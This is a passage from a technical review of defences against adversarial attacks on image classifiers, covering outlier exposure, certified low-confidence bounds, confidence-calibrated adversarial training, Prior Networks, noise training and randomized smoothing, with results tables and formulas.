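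Outlier exposure without the search gave no robustness, just as CEDA had given none on CIFAR-10. With the search, the network correctly classified about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, even though training never perturbed a labelled image. Augustin and colleagues suggest that attacking outliers stops irrelevant features from changing the network's confidence, and that this carries over to real images. Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone.

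However, the benefit varied widely. On ImageNet photographs of animals, with an L2 radius of 3.5, ACET reached 6.2%, compared with 47.7% for adversarial training. ACET was also difficult to train. On CIFAR-10, it needed a smaller network than the other methods because the attack stopped working partway through training the larger one.

### Certified low confidence

Attacks are a poor way to confirm that confidence is low everywhere around an outlier. Training on outliers tends to flatten a network's output around them, and if all the neurons in one layer output zero, the gradient is exactly zero. PGD then stays where it started, so a vulnerable network can look robust. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, dealt with this by computing an upper bound on the confidence any attack could produce.

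Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If a neuron computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The final ranges limit how far one class score can exceed another, and thus how confident the network can be. Training lowers this limit around outliers. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way was guaranteed to have confidence below 22.7% in every class for all images within radius 0.01 of one photograph of a chimpanzee.

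The table shows how well several CIFAR-10 networks separated clean test images from CIFAR-100 photographs, before and after an attack of radius 0.01 that raised the networks' confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs. All methods except ordinary training used web photographs as outliers.

| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | none |
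| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | none |
| CEDA | 0.918 | 0.319 | none |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | none |
| GOOD, bound on the easiest 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

ACET resisted the attack best, but it did poorly in a later test. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained it with a different set of photographs and attacked it from more varied starting points. Its AUROC under attack was then only 0.040 on CIFAR-100. They note that ACET training is inconsistent and sometimes gives almost no robustness. The original figure of 0.112 for adversarially altered noise images came from a single type of attack, so it may be too favourable.

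Meinke and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy that GOOD's bounds can cause by splitting the task between two networks. A small one estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is an ordinary image rather than an outlier, and a normal classifier supplies the class probabilities $c_k(x)$. The combined prediction is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Since $c_k(x)$ is at most 1, an upper bound on $q$ also limits the overall confidence. If interval bounds show that $q$ never exceeds 0.2 near an outlier, a ten-class model's confidence there is at most $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$. The design also prevents confidence from growing as inputs move away from the data. The small network's last layer has only negative weights on nonnegative values, so under a mild condition $q$ falls to zero as an input grows, and every class ends up with probability $1/K$.

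The combined model classified 94.99% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost the same as an ordinary network's 95.01%. Its guaranteed AUROC against SVHN images was 0.533, while attacks reduced the AUROC of outlier exposure from 0.973 to 0.000. The guarantee is modest and covers only attacks that start from outliers, not from ordinary images such as a photograph of a cat. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) addresses both kinds of input by adding a model that removes noise from images before classification.

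### Noise compared with more realistic outliers

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, found that the choice of outliers matters a great deal, even when training searches for worst cases. Their method creates outliers that resemble the training images but belong to other categories. It finds words close in meaning to a class name, or adds a word for a defect, such as "broken", and uses an image generator to change real images to match. It discards results that still look like the original class. A classifier then learns to put these outliers in an extra class, with 10-step PGD attacks on both real images and outliers during training.

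In the main comparison, one class of a dataset counted as normal and all the others as outliers. The attacks used 1,000 PGD steps at radius 8/255 and tried to make normal images look like outliers and outliers look normal. The figures are AUROCs:

| Training outliers | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 0.644 | 0.152 | 0.601 | 0.116 |
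| ImageNet photographs | Yes | 0.873 | 0.693 | 0.900 | 0.428 |
| Generated to resemble the normal class | Yes | 0.874 | 0.702 | 0.994 | 0.946 |
| Generated to resemble the normal class | No | 0.931 | 0.000 | 0.984 | 0.000 |

The best outliers gave protection only with adversarial training, and noise gave little even then. Mirzaei and colleagues did not test noise without adversarial training. The nearest equivalent is CEDA, which was tested on a different task. For CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as the generated outliers, so generating outliers mattered mainly for datasets unlike ImageNet.

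A simple model in the paper illustrates why distant outliers are less useful for training. Normal inputs and outliers each form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between the normal cloud and the training outliers. Suppose the real outliers are centred 4 units from the normal cloud and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers are also 4 units away, the attacker can get 6.7% of the real outliers accepted as normal. If the training outliers are farther away in the same direction, the boundary moves outwards and the share rises to 30.9% at 6 units and 69.1% at 8 units.

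Mirzaei and colleagues argue that useful outliers must be close to the training data, varied, and different in meaning from the normal images. Real images with small uniform noise are very close, but they don't differ in meaning, since a photo of a cat with a little noise added still shows a cat.

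## Training for low confidence on real adversarial examples

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) runs an attack during training and teaches the network to be unsure of the resulting images. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) kept the structure of adversarial training but changed the attack's goal and the label that the network learns for the attacked image. Training the network to be uncertain on random noise would avoid the attack, which is the most computationally demanding part of CCAT, so CCAT's results provide a rough benchmark for noise training.

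### The attack and the fading label

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the point in the norm ball where the correct class has the lowest probability. If several wrong classes share the rest, though, the system rejects the input. CCAT instead searches for the point where the network is most confident in a single wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_\theta(k \mid x+\delta)$$

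The search takes 40 PGD steps with momentum, which carries part of the previous step's direction into the next one. It also uses backtracking: if a step fails to raise the wrong class's probability, the search cancels it and makes later steps smaller. Some searches start at the original image and others at a random distance from it.

The label for the attacked image mixes the correct label $e_y$, which gives class $y$ all the probability, with equal probability for all $K$ classes:

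$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{\rho}$$

The correct label fades as the largest pixel change grows, and at the full radius nothing remains of it. The exponent $\rho$ controls how fast it fades. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is:

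| Largest pixel change, as a share of the radius | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 41.4% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, which makes the target for the correct class drop almost abruptly. At a radius of 0.03, an adversarial change of one colour level is 13% of the radius and already lowers that target to 32%.

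Half of each batch is attacked images, and the other half is clean images with their usual labels. CCAT therefore needs about 21 gradient passes per image, plus an extra forward pass at each attack step to check whether the step helped.

Adversarial training makes the network confident everywhere inside the norm ball but doesn't specify where that confidence should stop, and adversarial examples often lie just beyond the edge. Stutz and colleagues used the uniform target because they expected a network that is unsure at the edge to stay unsure further out.

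### Error after rejection

Stutz and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold so that it accepted 99% of the clean images it classified correctly. They then attacked 1,000 test images with seven kinds of attack, some with as many as 50 restarts, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. An image counted as an error if the system accepted a wrong answer on either the clean or the attacked version. They divided the number of errors by the number of images with at least one accepted version. Since almost every correctly classified clean image passes the threshold, the result is close to the share of undetected errors.

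The table compares CCAT with adversarial training that also attacks half of each batch. Both used the same type of small network.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error after rejection | Attacked error after rejection | Attacked error without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CCAT | 0.1% | 7.4% | 48.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | Adversarial | 2.5% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
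| SVHN, 0.03 | CCAT | 2.1% | 39.1% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial | 15.5% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% |

CCAT did better than adversarial training on SVHN and worse on the other two datasets. Its lower clean error also makes the gap on CIFAR-10 look smaller. The rate of accepted errors caused by the attack is 59.9% for CCAT and 47.6% for adversarial training. Larger networks with other forms of adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 error to about 45%.

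The last column shows that CCAT's protection comes almost entirely from the threshold. Without it, an attacker could fool the network on nearly every SVHN and CIFAR-10 image. When Stutz and colleagues made the threshold stricter, allowing the system to reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, CCAT's error fell only to 36.5% on SVHN and 66.0% on CIFAR-10, so most of the remaining adversarial examples had confidence well above the original threshold.

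### Attacks that differ from the training attack

CCAT had its largest advantage on attacks that neither method had trained on. All figures are errors after rejection, except in the last row, which gives the share of attacked noise images that the system accepted.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
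| L2, radius 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to up to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Noise images altered to raise confidence | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The L2 figures for CCAT must be too low. No point in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.03 is more than 1.66 from the original image, so the L2 ball of radius 2 contains that whole ball. An L2 attacker can therefore use every adversarial example found in the smaller ball, and the L2 error should be at least 39.1% on SVHN and 68.4% on CIFAR-10. The L2 attacks missed many errors that the L-infinity attacks had found. CCAT still looks much better than adversarial training on SVHN, where adversarial training had an error of 99.4%, but the improvement is smaller than the one in the table.

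Stutz and colleagues also pooled the unseen attacks, counting an image as an error if any of them succeeded. CCAT's error was then 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training's was more than 99% on both.

CEDA trained its classifier on noise images, but the classifier became confident again once an attacker altered them. CCAT used no noise images in training, and its classifier still rejected every altered one, although the attack radius in this test was only 0.03.

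### The effort needed to find confident errors

CCAT's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attack optimizes. On CIFAR-10, its error after rejection was 9.8% under standard PGD, which lowers the probability of the correct class, but 63.0% under PGD that raised the probability of a wrong class. The adversarially trained network's error was similar under the two attacks, at 61.4% and 60.9%.

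The number of steps and the starting point mattered too. These are errors after rejection on SVHN at radius 0.03, and all but the last row come from attacks that maximize confidence in a wrong class:

| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the original image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps from the original image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps from the original image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
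| 2,000 steps from the original image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from one random point | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| 300 steps without momentum or backtracking | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Worst case over all attacks and restarts | 56.0% | 39.1% |

Training used 40-step attacks, and a 40-step attack at test time caused few errors. An attack with 25 times as many steps raised the error rate nearly sixfold, and combining all attacks raised it again. The network had partly learned to defeat the kind of search used in training. Stutz and colleagues correctly conclude that CCAT is harder to attack than an adversarially trained network, but its error rate kept rising as they tried more attacks, so the true worst case may be above 39.1%. The error rates for adversarial training changed much less and are probably closer to the true worst case.

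### Noise in place of the attack

Deleting the attack and drawing $\delta$ at random would turn CCAT into noise training. But small uniform noise makes the fading label useless. The label depends on the largest pixel change, and at least one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image nearly always shifts by almost the full $\varepsilon$. The chance that every shift stays below 99% of $\varepsilon$ is $0.99^{3072}$, less than one in ten trillion. Every noisy copy would therefore get a practically uniform label, whatever $\rho$ is.

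Training on noise without the fade may not lose much. When Stutz and colleagues varied $\rho$ on CIFAR-10 and tested with one type of attack, the error after rejection was 72.4% at $\rho = 1$ and 63.0% at both 10 and 12, so a nearly abrupt switch worked best. SVHN showed no clear trend. But CCAT also trains on perturbations of many sizes, whereas uniform noise puts all its samples in a thin shell at an L2 distance of about 0.96 from the clean image. The noise objective therefore doesn't specify how confident the network should be between the image and that shell.

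A simple fix would be to draw the radius of the noise first, evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and then draw the noise within it. With $\rho = 10$, the correct label would have an average weight of about 1/11, and its weight would be above 0.1 in about a fifth of the samples. This would restore the gradual transition without computing any gradients, but the noise would still almost never point in a direction that fools the network.

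Stutz and colleagues do not report a version of CCAT trained on noise, but their other results suggest that it would do worse than the original. When they used a 40-step search in training, longer searches still found many confident errors, and random noise finds far fewer adversarial examples than a 40-step search does.

They did use random points as an attack, drawing 5,000 per image, each with a random direction and a random size up to the full radius. Even at the full radius, such a point is typically only about 0.45 from the original image in L2 distance, less than half as far as small uniform noise, because one extreme value sets the scale for all the others. They pooled the results with those of several stronger black-box attacks. On SVHN, the pooled attacks caused accepted errors on 3.7% of images, so the random points alone caused no more than that. On CIFAR-10, the pooled figure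 was 41.6%, but attacks that refine their inputs by querying the network could account for nearly all of it.

Training a network to be uncertain on attacks can also make it uncertain on noise, though the reverse has not been shown. CCAT networks rejected every test image with added Gaussian noise or shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks accepted some of these images and misclassified about 15% of those they accepted.

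### Prior Networks trained on one-step attacks

Training on noise takes little compute compared with CCAT, which needs a long attack. But Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, trained on FGSM examples, which need just one extra gradient pass each. Their label also differs from CCAT's because it teaches the network to be unsure while still ranking the correct class first.

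A Prior Network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. A large $\alpha_0$ means high confidence in the probabilities themselves. This allows the network to distinguish an image that really could be either of two classes from an unfamiliar one.

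In the experiments with ten classes, the target for the correct class was 101 for a clean image and 2 for an attacked image. The target for every other class was 1 in both cases. The table shows what these targets imply. Mutual information, the total entropy minus the average entropy of the possible lists of probabilities, measures how unsure the network is of those probabilities.

| Image | Correct class | Each other class | Entropy | Mutual information |
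|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8% | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Attacked | 18.2% | 9.1% | 2.27 | 0.34 |

Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\text{prediction} \,\|\, \text{target})$. An earlier version used the forward divergence, which caused problems when classes overlapped. If similar images are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the forward divergence averages two distributions that each peak at one class, and the network predicts a wide distribution to cover both peaks. The reverse divergence averages the $\alpha$ targets, giving 51 for both cat and dog, so the network can confidently predict even chances. On CIFAR-10, with photographs from another dataset as outliers, the forward version misclassified 14.7% of test images and the reverse version 7.5%.

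For adversarial training, Malinin and Gales aimed each FGSM attack at a random wrong class and drew the perturbation size from a distribution with a typical scale of 30 colour levels. They tested with up to 1,000 PGD steps within 30 levels, almost four times the usual radius on CIFAR-10. They designed the test attack to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which changes the answer without changing the confidence or entropy.

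They measured the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that both change the answer and escape rejection, at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images rejected. The highest possible rate is 0.5, where the defense does no better than rejecting inputs at random. After 1,000 attack steps on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and versions of both that used dropout to estimate uncertainty. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

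At a rate of 0.25, the detector still rejects a quarter of clean images and lets a quarter of attacks through. CCAT's threshold rejects only 1% of correctly classified clean images, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The attack was also not fully matched to the defence, because it preserved the predicted probabilities while the detector used mutual information, which also depends on the size of the $\alpha$ values. An attack that tried to match the whole Dirichlet distribution was harder to optimize and did worse, so an attacker with a better search method might exceed 0.25. Malinin and Gales claim only that attacking a Prior Network takes more computation.

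This is a more demanding comparison for noise training than CCAT, because the training attack takes only one gradient step. But Malinin and Gales did not replace that step with noise either, so their experiment does not show how much the gradient contributed.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues proposed a different remedy for the poor uncertainty rankings they found among adversarially trained networks. In their evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the network also predicts a Dirichlet distribution, but it is trained to give an attacked image the same prediction as the clean one, with the same certainty, rather than to meet a fixed uncertainty target.

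The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and adding 1 gives $\alpha_c$. On clean images, one loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others. A second loss measures how far an attack moves the logarithms of the $\alpha$ values:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D\big(\log\alpha,\, \log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

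The attack uses PGD to maximize $D$. Sournac and colleagues proved that if no $\log\alpha_c$ changes by more than $r$, no class probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$. For $r = 0.1$, a class probability can increase by at most 22%. Training does not guarantee any particular $r$, though, because PGD may miss the worst point.

They summarize the quality of a reject option with AUGRC, which is the share of inputs that are both accepted and misclassified, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Lower is better. AUGRC depends partly on accuracy, since a model with error rate $e$ cannot score below $e^2/2$. A model reaches this limit, given in the last column of the table, when it is more uncertain about every wrong answer than about any right one. The results are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with AutoAttack and basic data augmentation.

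| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked AUGRC | Best possible AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.70% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 9.75% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.60% |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 9.95% |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT also keep predictions on clean and attacked images close together. They were more accurate than plain adversarial training, but their scores were further from the best their accuracy allowed, which means they ranked their errors less well. EV-AT also had the higher accuracy, and it ranked its errors about as well as plain adversarial training did. A separate comparison used AutoAttack and limited the error rate among accepted images to 5%. Under that limit, TRADES-AWP could accept 26% of images, IKL-AT 23%, and EV-AT considerably more.

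Part of EV-AT's gain comes from adversarial weight perturbation, a technique some of its competitors share, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. Without it, EV-AT's average accuracy on clean and attacked images fell from 71.51% to 68.46%, and its average AUGRC rose from 6.67% to 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% of plain adversarial training with the same data augmentation. EV-AT's special attack mattered less. Replacing it with an ordinary attack on the correct label barely changed accuracy and lowered the AUGRC slightly, to 6.38%.

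A more serious gap in the evaluation is that AutoAttack and PGD were designed only to cause misclassification, not to cause it with low uncertainty. That difference mattered a great deal for the CCAT network, which Sournac and colleagues did not include in their comparison. EV-AT may be less sensitive to it, because it classifies many attacked images correctly even without rejection, but its AUGRC is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

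### Uncertain or correct?

These methods disagree about the right output for a slightly altered image. For a photograph of a cat attacked at full strength, they train towards the following predictions:

| Training | Target for the attacked cat |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cat 100% |
| CCAT | Every class 10% |
| Prior Network | Cat 18%, every other class 9% |
| EV-AT | The network's own prediction for the clean photograph |

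Stutz and colleagues support training for uncertainty with a small mathematical example. The only possible inputs are 0 and $\varepsilon$, and each lies in the norm ball around the other. The input 0 always belongs to class 2 and $\varepsilon$ to class 1, so a classifier can get both right. Let $p_0$ be the share of the data at 0, say 70%.

Adversarial training cannot classify both inputs correctly. For every image at 0, it also trains the network to predict class 2 wherever the network does worst, which may be at $\varepsilon$. For every image at $\varepsilon$, it likewise trains the network to predict class 1 where it does worst, which may be at 0. The expected loss is lowest when the network predicts class 2 with 70% probability and class 1 with 30% at both inputs. The network then misclassifies every image at $\varepsilon$, an error of $\min(p_0, 1-p_0) = 30\%$. Mixing in clean images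 does not help.

With CCAT, an image moved from one input to the other gets a 50–50 label. At 0, the clean images have a weight of 0.7 and a label of class 2, and the attacked images have a weight of 0.3 and an even label, so the best prediction is $0.7 + 0.15 = 85\%$ for class 2. At $\varepsilon$ it is $0.3 + 0.35 = 65\%$ for class 1. Both answers are correct. In general, the error is zero if

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) < \min\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)$$

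and CCAT always satisfies this, because its $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ is 0. The example fits the measured clean errors on CIFAR-10, which without rejection were 8.3% for ordinary training, 10.1% for CCAT and 16.6% for adversarial training on half of each batch. The argument does not depend on how the program chooses the perturbations, so noise training with a uniform target would have the same advantage. A uniform label favours no class and cannot outvote a correct one.

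The proposition is about clean accuracy, however, and CCAT gives no robustness in this example. To accept the clean images at $\varepsilon$, the system needs a threshold of 65% or lower. An attacker can then move any image from 0 to $\varepsilon$, or back, and the system accepts the other class's answer. Measured over the norm ball, the error is 100% for CCAT and 30% for the adversarially trained network. If an image moved exactly onto a member of another class really does belong to that class, then the ball is too large, since researchers choose small balls so that the true class stays the same.

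That assumption is also the main reason to want the correct answer. If the photograph still shows a cat, a correct answer exists, and a classifier that rejects the photograph fails to give it. Sournac and colleagues want a classifier to keep accepting altered images when the changes do not affect its answer, and to become uncertain only when it would otherwise be wrong. An attacker who cannot cause an undetected error may also settle for making the system reject everything, which can be harmful if a person must review each rejected input.

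CCAT's results on images of digits with ordinary defects show this drawback. On MNIST, the CCAT network rejected every digit with motion blur, while the adversarially trained network accepted 90.6% of them and misclassified only 0.3% of those it accepted. Without a reject option, CCAT misclassified 75.6% of the blurred digits and the adversarially trained network misclassified 2.7%. CCAT's average error on damaged MNIST images was lower, at 5.7% compared with 12.6%, which Stutz and colleagues count as an advantage, but that average covers only the images each network accepted.

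The best argument for training a network to be uncertain on adversarial examples is that it often can't classify them correctly. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network misclassified 99.4% of images under the L2 attack without rejecting them, and rejection would have been better in nearly all of these cases. The argument is weaker for random noise. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every attacked CIFAR-10 image, so training it to give those images a uniform label gives up very few correct answers. But the network usually classifies images with small uniform noise correctly, so using a uniform label for them gives up many correct answers.

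## Noise training that keeps the correct label

A network can also learn the correct label for noisy images. This avoids giving up correct answers and takes as little computation as training for uncertainty. The program adds random noise to each image and applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

Noise used only in training gives little protection against attacks. The protection is stronger, and comes with a mathematical guarantee, when the system also classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote.

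### Noise as extra training data

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on noisy images as a control for their adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at radius 0.25:

| Training | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Small uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Every pixel moved up or down by the full radius at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
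| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The random up-or-down noise was exactly as long as an FGSM perturbation, but it lowered the error by only about three points. The networks were also no less confident when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold would catch few of their errors. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search among all possible noisy copies for the few that are hard for the network to classify.

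Much larger noise did not help much either. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with noise drawn from either a cube or a Euclidean ball. They attacked each test image by moving it in a straight line along the gradient, up to an L2 length of 5, and recorded the shortest change that fooled the network. The table averages their results over the nine pairs:

| Training noise | Typical L2 length of noise | Test accuracy | Images fooled | Mean L2 length of attack |
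|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Cube, ±0.1 | 3.2 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Ball, radius 3.2 | 3.2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| Cube, ±0.5 | 16 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Ball, radius 16 | 16 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| Cube, ±1 | 32 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |
| Ball, radius 32 | 32 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Training with the strongest noise, which can change a pixel from black to white, lowered accuracy by about nine points, and attacks needed perturbations only about 10% larger. Even that gain may not be real. Sutton and colleagues point out that the less accurate networks misclassify many images near the decision boundary, so the average leaves out the images that are easiest to attack.

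After training with the weakest noise, which is still about three times the usual radius, the perturbations in successful attacks were little more than half as long as without noise training. The boundary may have moved closer to the images, or the gradient may have pointed more directly toward a boundary that was already close. A straight-line attack cannot show which explanation is right. Ford and colleagues, however, measured a moderate gain in robustness from training with Gaussian noise.

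### Random noise as the threat

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods, including training on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, using 229 networks and seven datasets. It measured robustness to adversarial perturbations and probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a classifier gives the correct answer after a random perturbation. In most cases, adversarial training gave better results on both, even though noise training should do best against random noise. Methods based on random perturbations kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

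This advantage is one-way because a network that classifies every point in the norm ball correctly must also classify random points in it correctly, but the reverse does not hold.

Some methods in the comparison train on the worst of several random perturbations instead of the average one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all, with much less computation than adversarial training. But the worst of a few random perturbations is still much weaker than an adversarial one. For a linear score with equal-sized weights on a CIFAR-10 image, the worst of 20 noisy copies typically shifts the score about 2% as much as an attacker could.

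Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, 2026) also aim for robustness to random noise, but they train on adversarial examples. They generate several for each image with a partly random gradient search and weight each one by $e^{-c \cdot \text{loss}}$, scaled so the weights sum to one. If $c = 1$ and two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 88% and 12%, so the network learns mainly from the examples with lower loss. Their method consistently improved probabilistic robustness, and the weighting also helped ordinary PGD training.

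### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made noise part of the classifier. Their system starts with an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier. To classify an image, it makes many copies with Gaussian noise, runs $f$ on each one and outputs the class with the most votes:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

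If the top class receives a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class more than $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.32.

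The proof considers how much an attacker can change the vote by moving the image. Noisy copies of the moved image come from nearly the same region as copies of the original, so a small move can change the vote only slightly. With two classes, the worst base classifier consistent with the original vote has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move $\delta$. Its vote for the top class falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

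In the example, a move of length 0.2 lowers the vote at worst from 90% to 68.5%, and a move of length 0.32 lowers it at worst to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier.

The guarantee covers only the vote, so a single prediction by $f$ may still be wrong within the certified radius. Smoothing a linear two-class classifier doesn't change its predictions, and $R$ is the distance from the input to its decision boundary.

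Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random sampling need exponentially many samples in high dimensions, because so few samples change the classifier's answer. This is a strong objection to using noise to search for errors. But smoothing only has to estimate how often the classifier gives each answer on noisy copies of an input, and the number of samples needed for a given precision does not depend on the dimension.

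The result is still limited because the base classifier has to handle random noise much larger than the adversarial perturbations the method protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical L2 length of 13.9, about 43 times the certified radius of 0.32.

This has a cost in accuracy, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct without attack | Certified L2 radius | Correct and certified |
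|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity ball. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

Smoothing also moves much of the computation from training to use. Nobody can compute the vote exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to certify it, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower confidence limit on the vote is 99.93%, which caps the certified radius at 0.80 for $\sigma = 0.25$.

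### Stability training

A large certified radius requires a base classifier that usually gets noisy copies right. Researchers therefore often train it on such copies with the correct label. Carmon and colleagues instead used stability training, which applies the label only to the clean image and rewards the network for making the same prediction on noisy copies:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)}\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

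Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" 90% on a clean image. The second term is 0 if the network also gives "cat" 90% on the noisy copy, and 0.37 if it gives both classes 50%. This term therefore penalizes the 50–50 prediction, whereas an uncertainty target would reward it.

The second term needs no label, so the classifier can also train on unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 of them to CIFAR-10 and used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels. Certified L2 accuracy was about 5 points higher than with stability training on the labelled images alone.

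To get robustness without a vote, they replaced the random copy in the second term with one found by a PGD-style attack. Trained with the extra images, this network classified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack they tried at radius 8/255. Attacks can also help with smoothing. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lists adversarial training among the methods that later researchers used to increase the certified radius.

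### Certifying a classifier that can reject

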